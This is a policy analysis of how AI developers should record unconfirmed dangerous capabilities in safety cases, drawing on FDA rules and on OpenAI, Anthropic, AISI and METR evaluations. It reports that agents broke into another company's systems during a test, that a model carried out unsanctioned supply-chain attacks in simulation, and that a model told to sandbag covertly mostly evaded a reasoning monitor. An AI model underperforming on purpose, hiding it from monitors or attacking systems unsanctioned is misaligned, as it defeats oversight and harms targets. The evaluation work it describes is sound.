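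Listing unreplicated capabilities could also weaken trust in a safety case. The relevant experience comes mostly from medicine. The US drug regulator, the FDA, revised its rules on safety reports from clinical trials (2010) partly because companies may have been reporting too many serious events, which made the important reports harder to review. Drug labels had a similar problem. According to the FDA's *requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2006), they had grown so long and complex that doctors had trouble finding the critical information. A safety case full of doubtful entries could plausibly have the same problem, though for AI this is still conjecture. Much depends on what the entry claims. Ten failed reruns would embarrass a developer that wrote "the model can do this", but not one that wrote "the model did this once, and we are investigating".

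Finally, a single success is poor evidence of reliability because it is compatible with a wide range of success rates. Reliability matters less when the attacker can easily recognise a success. Someone with an unreliable model can test each exploit it writes and keep trying until one works. A novice who asks for help with a difficult laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good, so a model that is right one time in 50 is of little use to them. Doubt about reliability is therefore a good reason not to count some biological capabilities after one success, but a poor reason not to count most cyber capabilities.

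### Weighing the two errors

A developer can err by counting a capability that is absent or by omitting one that is present, and a rule from standard decision theory weighs these errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, C1 the cost of counting an absent capability, and C2 the cost of omitting a present one. Counting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, because it is a mistake only if the capability is absent. Omitting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Counting is the cheaper choice when

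*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose that omitting a real capability is 20 times as costly as counting a false one. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. Suppose also that:

- before the test, the developer gives the capability a 5% chance of being present;
- if it is present, the model succeeds in 20% of runs;
- if it is absent, an artefact will still produce at least one success in the first three runs 5% of the time.

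The testers do three runs and see a success. To find the new probability that the capability is present, imagine 10,000 investigations of three runs each. The capability is present in 500 of them, and at least one run succeeds in 244 of those (48.8%, or 1 − 0.8³). It is absent in the other 9,500, and artefacts produce a success in 475 of those. Of the 719 investigations with a success, 244 involve a real capability, so the probability is about 34%, far above the threshold.

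Counting all 719 would include 475 false entries, roughly two for every real one, for a total loss of 475 times C1. Omitting the 244 real capabilities would result in a larger loss, 4,880 times C1.

Suppose that the testers find and fix whatever might have caused the artefact, so that it can't recur, and then ten more runs all fail. A model with the capability would fail ten times in a row 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰). About 26 of the 244 real capabilities would produce this result, along with all 475 artefacts, so the probability that the capability is real falls to about 5.2%. That is still slightly above 4.8%, but an eleventh failure would lower it to 4.2%.

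The result is so close that a detail of the wording can change the answer. The calculation assumes that *at least* one of the first three runs succeeded. If the testers instead use the fact that *exactly* one did, and artefacts produce that outcome 5% of the time, the probability is 29% after the success and 4.2% after the ten failures, and the developer would drop the entry.

Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

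| Change | Threshold | After the success | After ten failures | Failures needed to fall below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 34% | 5.2% | 11 |
| Omission costs 5 times as much, not 20 | 16.7% | 34% | 5.2% | 5 |
| Omission costs 100 times as much | 1.0% | 34% | 5.2% | 18 |
| 1% chance beforehand, not 5% | 4.8% | 9% | 1.0% | 4 |
| 20% chance beforehand | 4.8% | 71% | 21% | 18 |
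| Artefacts 20% of the time, not 5% | 4.8% | 11% | 1.4% | 5 |
| Artefacts 1% of the time | 4.8% | 72% | 22% | 18 |
| Success rate of 5%, not 20% | 4.8% | 13% | 8.2% | 22 |
| Success rate of 50% | 4.8% | 48% | 0.1% | 5 |

In every row the developer should count the capability straight after the success. Changing a single input would reverse that decision only if the developer started with a probability below about 0.5%, thought an omission was less than twice as bad as a false entry, or expected artefacts more than half the time. The decision after ten failures is much more sensitive to the inputs, and changes in four of the eight variations. So under this rule the case for counting a capability before anyone has replicated it is fairly firm, but whether the entry should stay depends on the reruns.

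In the example, the 5% starting probability is already above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should have counted the capability before anyone ran the test. This isn't absurd, because omitting a capability amounts to claiming that it is absent, and at this threshold the developer needs to be more than 95.2% sure of that. Reviewers who presume a system unsafe ask for something similar. Still, a developer that applied the rule to every capability with a 5% chance of being present would have a very long list of capabilities, most of which the system would lack.

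The example also gives a good reason to require replication. If the developer counted nothing until at least one of ten reruns succeeded, it would avoid all 475 false entries but miss 26 real capabilities, for a total cost of 524 times C1. The total for counting everything is 475 times C1, so the two policies are about equally good. With 20 reruns, the developer would miss only about three real capabilities, and the total would drop to 56 times C1. On these numbers, a replication requirement is clearly better if reruns are quick and the model is not in use. But the calculation omits what happens during the wait and assumes a 20% success rate. At 2%, 20 reruns would miss about two-thirds of the real capabilities. A developer can get most of the benefit of both policies by counting the capability now and withdrawing the entry if enough good reruns fail.

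Barrett and colleagues used the same reasoning when they asked whether each piece of DeepMind's evidence was more likely if the claim was true or if it was false. They declined to assign figures because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead, they graded the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. That seems wise for a verdict on a whole safety case. For a single entry, the arithmetic is still worth doing, because two people who disagree can use it to find out whether they differ on the consequences of a wrong decision, the chance of an artefact or the starting probability, and whether the difference would change the decision.

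The developer should write down its inputs before the test. Most of C1 falls on the developer and its customers, while C2 falls largely on the public, so a developer that estimates the ratio after an unwelcome success will be tempted to make it small. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to build many of the capabilities that would undermine their own safety cases. A starting probability carried over from last year's model will therefore often be too low.

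### Capabilities that support the safety case

The capabilities discussed so far have been adverse, meaning that they weaken the safety case. Other capabilities support it. For example, if a developer uses one model to monitor another's conversations for signs of misuse, the control argument depends on the monitoring model being good at detecting misuse.

For a supporting capability, the worse error is instead to count one that is absent, because the developer would then rely on a monitor that doesn't work. If that error is 20 times as bad as failing to count a capability that is present, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%. The evidence that gave a probability of 34% would fall far short of this threshold, though it would be more than enough to count an adverse capability.

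Claims about a monitor also need a different kind of evidence, because a monitor has to succeed nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. Catching one planted attack is almost no evidence that a monitor is that reliable, though a single unexpected miss should worry the developer. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need it to catch 299 in a row, and those attacks would have to resemble the attacks of people trying to evade it.

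Anthropic made this distinction in hypothetical safety cases it sketched in 2024 for much more capable models. The imagined developers presume that their model can sabotage their work because they can't rule it out. But they have to validate that their monitoring would catch the sabotage, partly by trying it on models deliberately made to misbehave.

The same capability can be adverse in one part of a safety case and supporting in another. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities helps attackers, but it also helps a model review its developer's code. If the probability that the model has this skill is 34%, the developer should assume that it does when arguing about attacks and that it doesn't when arguing about code review. Each assumption is the cautious one for its argument, much as engineers design a bridge for the heaviest traffic and the weakest steel they might get.

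### The comparison with drug labels

US drug law has a rule of this kind for side effects. Under 21 CFR 201.57 (2017), the federal regulation on prescription drug labels, a manufacturer must warn of any clinically significant hazard once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug. This duty applies even before causation has been definitely established, but it isn't enough that patients fell ill while taking the drug. According to the legal blog Schachtman Law, an older rule for drugs approved before July 2001 requires only reasonable evidence of "an association".

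Under the same regulation, a manufacturer that wants to claim a benefit needs substantial evidence, which for most drugs must come from adequate and well-controlled studies. Warnings require less evidence than claims of benefit, for much the same reason that adverse capabilities require less than supporting ones. But more drastic advice requires more evidence. A contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to certain patients at all, must rest on known hazards, not theoretical possibilities. A developer could likewise record a capability on modest evidence and require more before withdrawing the model from sale.

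Repetition does have a place in the assessment. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) lists seven factors that bear on whether the evidence is reasonable. One is what happened when patients stopped taking the drug and then took it again, which is the closest equivalent to repeating a test. Others are whether larger doses have larger effects and whether related drugs cause the same reaction. None of the seven is required, and manufacturers should even warn of some reactions that nobody has yet seen with the drug, if its chemistry or class makes them likely. Testers of AI models could look for similar signs, such as whether the success rate rises with more computing time or whether a closely related model can do the same task.

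The rules for drugs still in trials are a closer guide to whether a capability must replicate. *IND safety reporting* (eCFR, the online federal regulations) requires a company to report a serious and unexpected event if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. A single case can be enough if the event is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs, as some kinds of liver injury are. If the event is common among such patients anyway, the company has to compare groups and show that it happens more often with the drug. The number of cases needed therefore depends on how often the event would occur without the drug. In the worked example, the number of successes needed depends in the same way on the chance of an artefact. One working exploit for a freshly written program may be enough, because it is hard to produce by accident. Guessing gets a five-option multiple-choice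 question right one time in five, so a single correct answer is very weak evidence.

The FDA has also debated how much evidence that a drug caused an event should be needed before a company must report it. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* recounts that in 2003 the agency proposed making companies report any serious, unexpected event for which they couldn't rule out the drug as the cause. The proposal was poorly received, and in 2010 the agency settled on "evidence to suggest a causal relationship" instead. AI developers have since adopted "cannot rule out" as the standard for some of their own decisions.

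Under FDA (2008), manufacturers could add a warning before the agency approved it only if there was sufficient evidence of a causal association. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that companies would use this requirement to delay early warnings to doctors and patients. It also argued that the standard for when a company *must* change a label needn't be the same as the standard for when it *may*. This distinction would also suit safety cases. A developer could let any of its evaluators add a capability to the safety case on slight evidence, and require the company to add it when the evidence was stronger.

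The comparison with drug warnings fails in several ways. A drug usually stays on the market after a new warning, but a new capability can remove the main support from an argument for releasing a model. Wrongly recording a capability may therefore harm an AI developer more than a false warning harms a drug company. The causal question also differs, because patients fall ill for many reasons and the drug may not be one of them, while doubts about a model's success on a task are usually about the test.

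Other differences favour a lower bar for AI. Attackers look for whatever a model can do and share what they find, whereas patients don't go looking for side effects. A drug on the market keeps the same active ingredient for decades, so reports about it accumulate. But developers replace their models every few months, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that evidence about an earlier model doesn't apply to a later one by default. A model would often be obsolete before enough reports came in to prove a capability by the standards of medicine.

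## Assuming a capability before it is confirmed

When developers cannot rule out a capability, they have mostly treated the model provisionally as though it had it, applied the safeguards the capability would require, and continued testing. Anthropic did this for capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for those related to biological weapons in July 2025. OpenAI did the same for Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026 and concluded 25 days later that the model had them.

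### Four states

A safety case that works this way has to record how sure the developer is of each capability. Four labels are enough.

| State | What it means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noted | Someone has seen a success, and nobody has finished checking it | Save the model version and the logs, look for artefacts within days, and make no release decision that relies on the model lacking the capability |
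| Provisional entry | The checks found no artefact, or the tests are too weak or too close to the line to rule the capability out | Argue the safety case as if the model had the capability, apply the matching safeguards, and name the test that would settle the question |
| Confirmed entry | The developer has concluded that the capability is present | Keep the safeguards for as long as the entry stands, and measure how reliable and how cheap the capability is |
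| Judged absent | Well-elicited tests give enough evidence for an inability argument | Record the evidence and the margin of safety, and test again when the model, its tools or the prompting improve |

A capability that nobody has tested for doesn't belong in any of these rows, and the developer can't rely on the model lacking it. The scheme covers only adverse capabilities.

Developers don't use these four names, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of each. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse requests. One of the model's answers on evading biosecurity screening was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method was efficient or reliable, so its practical value is uncertain and the capability is noted. OpenAI treats Astra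 as High in biology as a precaution, so that capability is provisional, while Critical in cyber is confirmed because OpenAI has concluded that Astra reaches it. OpenAI judges that Astra has reached neither High in AI self-improvement nor Critical in biology, so both are absent.

OpenAI writes in the card's summary that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, but in the detailed section it writes only that it is treating Astra as High and that laboratory studies may change the conclusion. Anyone who read only the summary would mistake a provisional classification for a confirmed one.

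### The early precautionary decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which meant filters aimed at questions about weapons and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4.

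OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the product as High in biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had already announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the threshold and had described the safeguards it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

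In February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber, again as a precaution. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy revision, quotes the definition of that level. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on targets that are "reasonably hardened" against them.

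In all three cases the developer decided at release, with safeguards ready to switch on. The entry changed how the developer released the model but had little effect on whether it did. Astra was a harder test of the method because OpenAI made that entry while it was still developing the model.

### Astra on 7 August

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

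On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It published no scores, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that the company didn't specify which of the two criteria was at issue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary. The entry was therefore provisional, and it rested on evidence that outsiders could not check.

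The entry immediately led OpenAI to pause all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. The extra monitoring of Astra began at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

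OpenAI paused a lot of work that August, only partly because of this entry. In July, during a test, its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models meant for release. In September the company linked that pause to the incident alone. The provisional entry more clearly explains the restrictions on Astra itself. On 18 August OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads to move to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

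OpenAI also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue after a top-priority monitoring alert. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. This applies the same principle as the provisional entry to a single alert.

### What changed the verdict

OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. It said it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations since August. It did not date the individual tests, so an outsider can't tell which were decisive, but they vary a great deal in what they can prove.

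Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is the least informative result. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The scoring is generous, since a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts gets the model's own code to run. OpenAI also suspects that Astra saw some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

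OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. Another new test used software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one. These results are much better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could hardly have remembered attacks on flaws that were still unpublished at its knowledge cutoff.

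The strongest evidence came from experiments on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the host computer. The experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the finished product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate experiment on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

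The second browser attack was a useful repetition because OpenAI changed the one condition that could have explained away the first success, and the model succeeded again.

The published evidence doesn't quite match the definition. The definition requires exploits at every level of severity in *many* hardened critical systems, but OpenAI describes full successes against only two hardened products. OpenAI also gives no success rate for either, so a reader can't tell whether Astra would manage the browser attack every time or one time in ten. OpenAI presents its conclusion as a judgement on all the evidence together, which seems reasonable for an adverse capability.

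### Whether anyone outside OpenAI confirmed it

OpenAI's system card includes only one outside evaluation of cyber capability, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server.

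Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Astra did break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need a second exploit to get past it. Both of OpenAI's criteria for Critical mention hardened targets. Irregular therefore replicated the jump in capability on its own tasks, but not the finding that put Astra over the threshold.

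Weaker elicitation by Irregular may account for the difference. OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and run for 41 hours on one browser, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI's two hardened targets may also have been easier than Irregular's. Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products while their makers repair the flaws. Those makers can check whether the exploits work, and a public statement from one of them would be useful confirmation.

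AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding about propensity adds to the reasons for concern about Astra, but it does not test whether the model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

The lack of full outside confirmation is no reason to downgrade the entry. It matters more for OpenAI's other announcement of 1 September, that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. OpenAI released it two days later. The main restriction is on who can use Astra's cyber skills. With the standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. For vetted users in a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. Defenders use such demonstrations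 to decide what to repair first, so the restriction has a drawback, which OpenAI acknowledged, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Confirming the entry changed little, because OpenAI had spent August building safeguards for a Critical model and most of them were in place by the time it decided that it had one. This is the best practical argument for provisional entries, since a developer that had waited for certainty would have started the work on 1 September. A less flattering reading is that OpenAI upgraded the entry when doing so no longer stood in the way of a release. Nothing it has published rules this out, although the tests could also plausibly have taken three and a half weeks.

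### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

Two months before the first Astra announcement, Anthropic faced a similar question about biology and answered it differently. By then, its policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is close to the threshold behind the Opus 4 decision, concerns help with known weapons for people with only a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the reasoning about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

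Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic treated CB-1 as present and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but acknowledged that this judgement was not clear-cut.

The two statements are compatible because significant help to a capable group meets CB-2 only if it extends to weapons that could do unprecedented damage. A model that saved a state laboratory six months of work on a known pathogen would be dangerous but would not meet CB-2.

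The judgement depends largely on whether the model can replace rare experts. According to *CB Threat Models*, Mythos Preview would have had to work at the level of a world-leading specialist or a top research team, and summarising published knowledge was not enough. One reason for the verdict of "not crossed" was that the model was poor at judging how complex an experiment should be. The same question arose in September with Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of that later decision, says Anthropic assessed whether the model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

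Anthropic asked in June whether its model had the capability, while OpenAI asked in August whether it could rule the capability out. For a model near the threshold, OpenAI's question leads to a provisional entry and Anthropic's leads to "not crossed", even if both companies draw the same probabilities from the same evidence. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had also asked whether it could rule the capability out.

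Under the decision rule for weighing false entries against omissions, an unclear judgement about a catastrophic capability is a reason to assume it, so Mythos 5 looks like a case for a provisional CB-2 entry. Anthropic could reply that it had already taken many of the precautions such an entry would bring. CyberScoop reported that its general release, Fable 5, passes queries on certain topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of biology questions affected as "sometimes comically" broad. The 5.1 versions kept the same division between a restricted general release and a form with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026).

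That reply is only partly convincing. Filters on a public product don't stop someone who steals the weights, and well-resourced attackers are the most able to steal them. With a provisional CB-2 entry, Anthropic would have had to argue that its security could keep those attackers out.

### When precaution becomes a habit

A provisional entry can easily become permanent. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, and 14 months later it still described Astra's High rating as precautionary. Anthropic also still treats several of its models as able to give the kind of help CB-1 describes.

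The evidence in OpenAI's system card suggests why the biology entry has lasted. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on experts' performance. Astra passed three, but one of those only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90% on a test with a threshold of 80%. OpenAI thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. More tests of this kind won't establish whether a novice with a model could make a weapon. OpenAI expects studies of people doing laboratory work to be more informative, but those are slow.

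The cyber entry took only 25 days to resolve because an exploit either runs or doesn't. How long a provisional entry lasts will therefore depend heavily on the subject. A long-lasting entry isn't necessarily a failure, particularly when models are improving, because an entry that was premature for one model may be correct for the next. It becomes a problem if nobody is trying to resolve it. When a developer makes an entry, it can guard against this by naming the test that would settle the question and setting a date and budget for it.

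"Cannot rule out" may also reward weak testing. A developer with poor tests can seldom rule anything out, and it gets credit for caution each time it admits this. The safeguards that follow each admission weaken this incentive, because they cost money and annoy customers, which gives the developer some reason to pay for better tests. Bad tests do much more harm when a developer uses them to conclude that a capability is absent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework for not mentioning a safety buffer, an allowance for what better elicitation would reveal.

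A developer that says it doesn't know whether a model has reached one capability level should therefore have to explain how it knows that the model hasn't reached the level above. OpenAI at least used separate tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra fell below the threshold on all four. For example, its best score on predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. But OpenAI admits that setting thresholds was difficult for three of the four tests. The results are also in doubt because OpenAI concluded from its work on sandbagging that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. When testers told Astra to do badly on a set of dangerous-knowledge questions and to hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly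 every time. Anthropic's position has a similar weakness. As far as MCNAIR knows, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from 28 May 2026, before the release of either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

The objection about selective use is the hardest to answer. Developers decide for themselves when to say that they can't rule out a capability, and they may do so when the safeguards are ready or when the label helps sales. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Calling a model the first to reach the Critical level warns people about it, but also advertises it to customers such as banks that want their own software tested.

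However, OpenAI says the new security standards that came with its August entry brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that wanted only publicity could have got it with less expense and delay. It is harder to detect a developer that has the same doubts about another capability but makes no entry. Anthropic may have had good reasons for asking different questions about Opus 4 and Mythos 5, but an outsider can't tell whether a developer changed its standard for good reasons or for convenience.

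Developers could make selective use harder by committing in advance to which results trigger a provisional entry and which safeguards follow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not specifying how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, the company was still defining some of its new security requirements while the model they applied to was partly paused. The critique also notes that outside review happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. If an external evaluator could make a provisional entry that the developer had to answer with evidence, the developer would no longer control when to be cautious. The evaluator would need enough access to the model to judge its capabilities, and Irregular's results suggest that findings can depend heavily on test conditions.

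## How replication standards differ between evaluations

How much repetition a result needs depends on the kind of test. Testers can rerun a short programming task dozens of times in a day, but a simulated attack on a company network uses so much computing that they may stop at ten attempts. A model that produces a mathematical proof doesn't need to be rerun, because anyone with the right software can check the proof. When an expert has spent days drawing dangerous advice out of a model, a second expert may be unable to reproduce the conversation.

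| Kind of evaluation | What testers repeat | Usual number of runs | What tends to go wrong | What a failed rerun means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks and question sets | Each task, ideally with varied prompts | 5 to 10 per task | Leaked answers, faulty graders, a tight limit on computing | The prompt or the limit may be at fault, so testers should change those before blaming the model |
| Cyber ranges | The whole attack, in a freshly rebuilt network | 5 to 10 | Too few runs to compare models, an early obstacle that hides later skills | Very little, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times running in one case out of six |
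| Time horizons | A whole suite of tasks | 6 to 8 per task | Few long tasks, cheating, rough estimates of human times | One failed task hardly moves the estimate, and a large shift may come from new tasks or new scoring |
| Results that anyone can check | The check | One search, several checks | A misstated problem, unrecorded human help | A failed check casts doubt on the result, while a failed search lowers only the estimate of reliability |
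| Expert red-teaming | The conversation, or the expert's whole search | No usual number | Missing transcripts, changed filters, differences between experts | The second expert may have been less skilled or taken another route |

The run counts come from two well-known outside testers. None of them approaches the 59 failures it takes to exclude a 5% success rate.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model can attack without causing real harm. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that AISI describes as having about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert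 would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get to the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26% to 88% for six.

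These intervals are wide, but they still show that each model can complete the attack. Even if the true success rate were 7%, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a three-in-four chance of completing it at least once. A developer needs no further runs before it drops an inability argument, the claim that its model can't take over a network like this one.

The newer Mythos checkpoint did better than the older one on both ranges, so it is probably more reliable, but the results don't establish that or show by how much. On the first range, the newer checkpoint had six successes and the older one three, out of 20 attempts between them. If both had the same success rate, nine successes would split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI also had results from a second range, Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system.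 The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one never did. If the older one had also had ten attempts, chance alone would give all three successes to the newer one about one time in ten.

Three completions each don't show that GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos checkpoint are equally capable, since their true success rates could be 10% and 60%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, and AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The discrepancy hardly matters to a safety case, since 2 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. It would matter if someone quoted the scores as 20% and 30% and treated the difference as evidence of progress.

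Adding the two Mythos results and reporting nine successes in 20 would also be wrong. The newer checkpoint was a different version of the model, so its ten attempts were not reruns of the first ten. As AISI pointed out, a capability can jump between versions of one model without a new release. A safety case entry should therefore name the checkpoint as well as the model.

Counting only completed attacks discards much of the evidence, because a model that gets stuck at step 31 of 32 scores the same as one that never starts. AISI therefore also records how many steps each model completes. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI ran several older models only five times with the full computing budget. Five failures can't exclude a success rate of 45%, so those models' low step counts are much better evidence of inability than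 their failure to finish.

Step counts can mislead too. When the older Mythos checkpoint failed at Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A developer that ignored the warning and claimed in April that the model lacked this ability would have had to withdraw the claim in May, when the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower.

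A run may also fail because of its token limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos was still improving at that limit, so its success rate of 3 in 10 applies only to that limit. AISI's suite of shorter tasks has a limit of 2.5 million tokens and includes only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the limit, but not the sixth. It solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

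AISI keeps the budget limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. A fixed, modest budget works well for tracking progress, but it is a bad standard for an inability argument, which has to allow for an attacker who spends more.

Testers also need to rebuild the network between attempts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the system. If a second run starts from the system as the first run left it, the second is easier than the first and not independent of it.

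Rerunning tests on AISI's ranges cannot show how a model would perform against an actively defended network, because the ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access. RAND notes that tests with live defenders are considerably more complex and expensive, so testers will probably run fewer of them.

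### Time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete in 50% of attempts. Task length is how long a human expert takes, and the model itself may be much faster.

METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, and records their times. The model then attempts each task several times. The number is six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and typically eight in an account that METR (2026) published in March. Reviewers check suspicious runs by hand, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the estimated chance of success is

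1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a two-hour horizon and β = 1, a model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

Rerunning the same tasks can add little information. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would therefore have learned almost nothing new from rerunning most of these tasks, and would have learned more from adding new ones.

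METR (2026) has tested the effect of changing both its software and its tasks. In January 2026 it compared five models on the same tasks under its old and new testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. All five new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. METR also enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and some horizons then changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and a fairly small part to the new software. A second team with its own tasks could therefore report a horizon 50% longer than the first team's even if neither made a mistake.

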